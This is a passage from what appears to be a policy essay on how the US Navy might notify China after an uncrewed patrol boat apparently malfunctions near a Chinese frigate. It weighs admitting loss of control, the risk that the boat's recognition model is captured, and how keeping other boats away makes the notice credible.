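The "control" field is the hardest one in the first message. The frigate's captain needs to know that radioing the boat's operators will not stop it, but admitting this could tempt him to seize it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it days later. If the Chinese navy captured the patrol boat, it might get the recognition model itself, which would reveal far more than any field in the notice. The Defense Department would do better to decide in advance of any incident whether and when an official may admit to losing control.

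Keeping its other boats away for three days lets the US Navy deal with a possible fault in them without describing the fault. The Chinese navy can check that the boats stay away. A navy that had ordered the approach to test the frigate's reactions could send the same notice and blame the software, but it would also have to keep its boats away, and Chinese officials would have less reason to believe its next notice.
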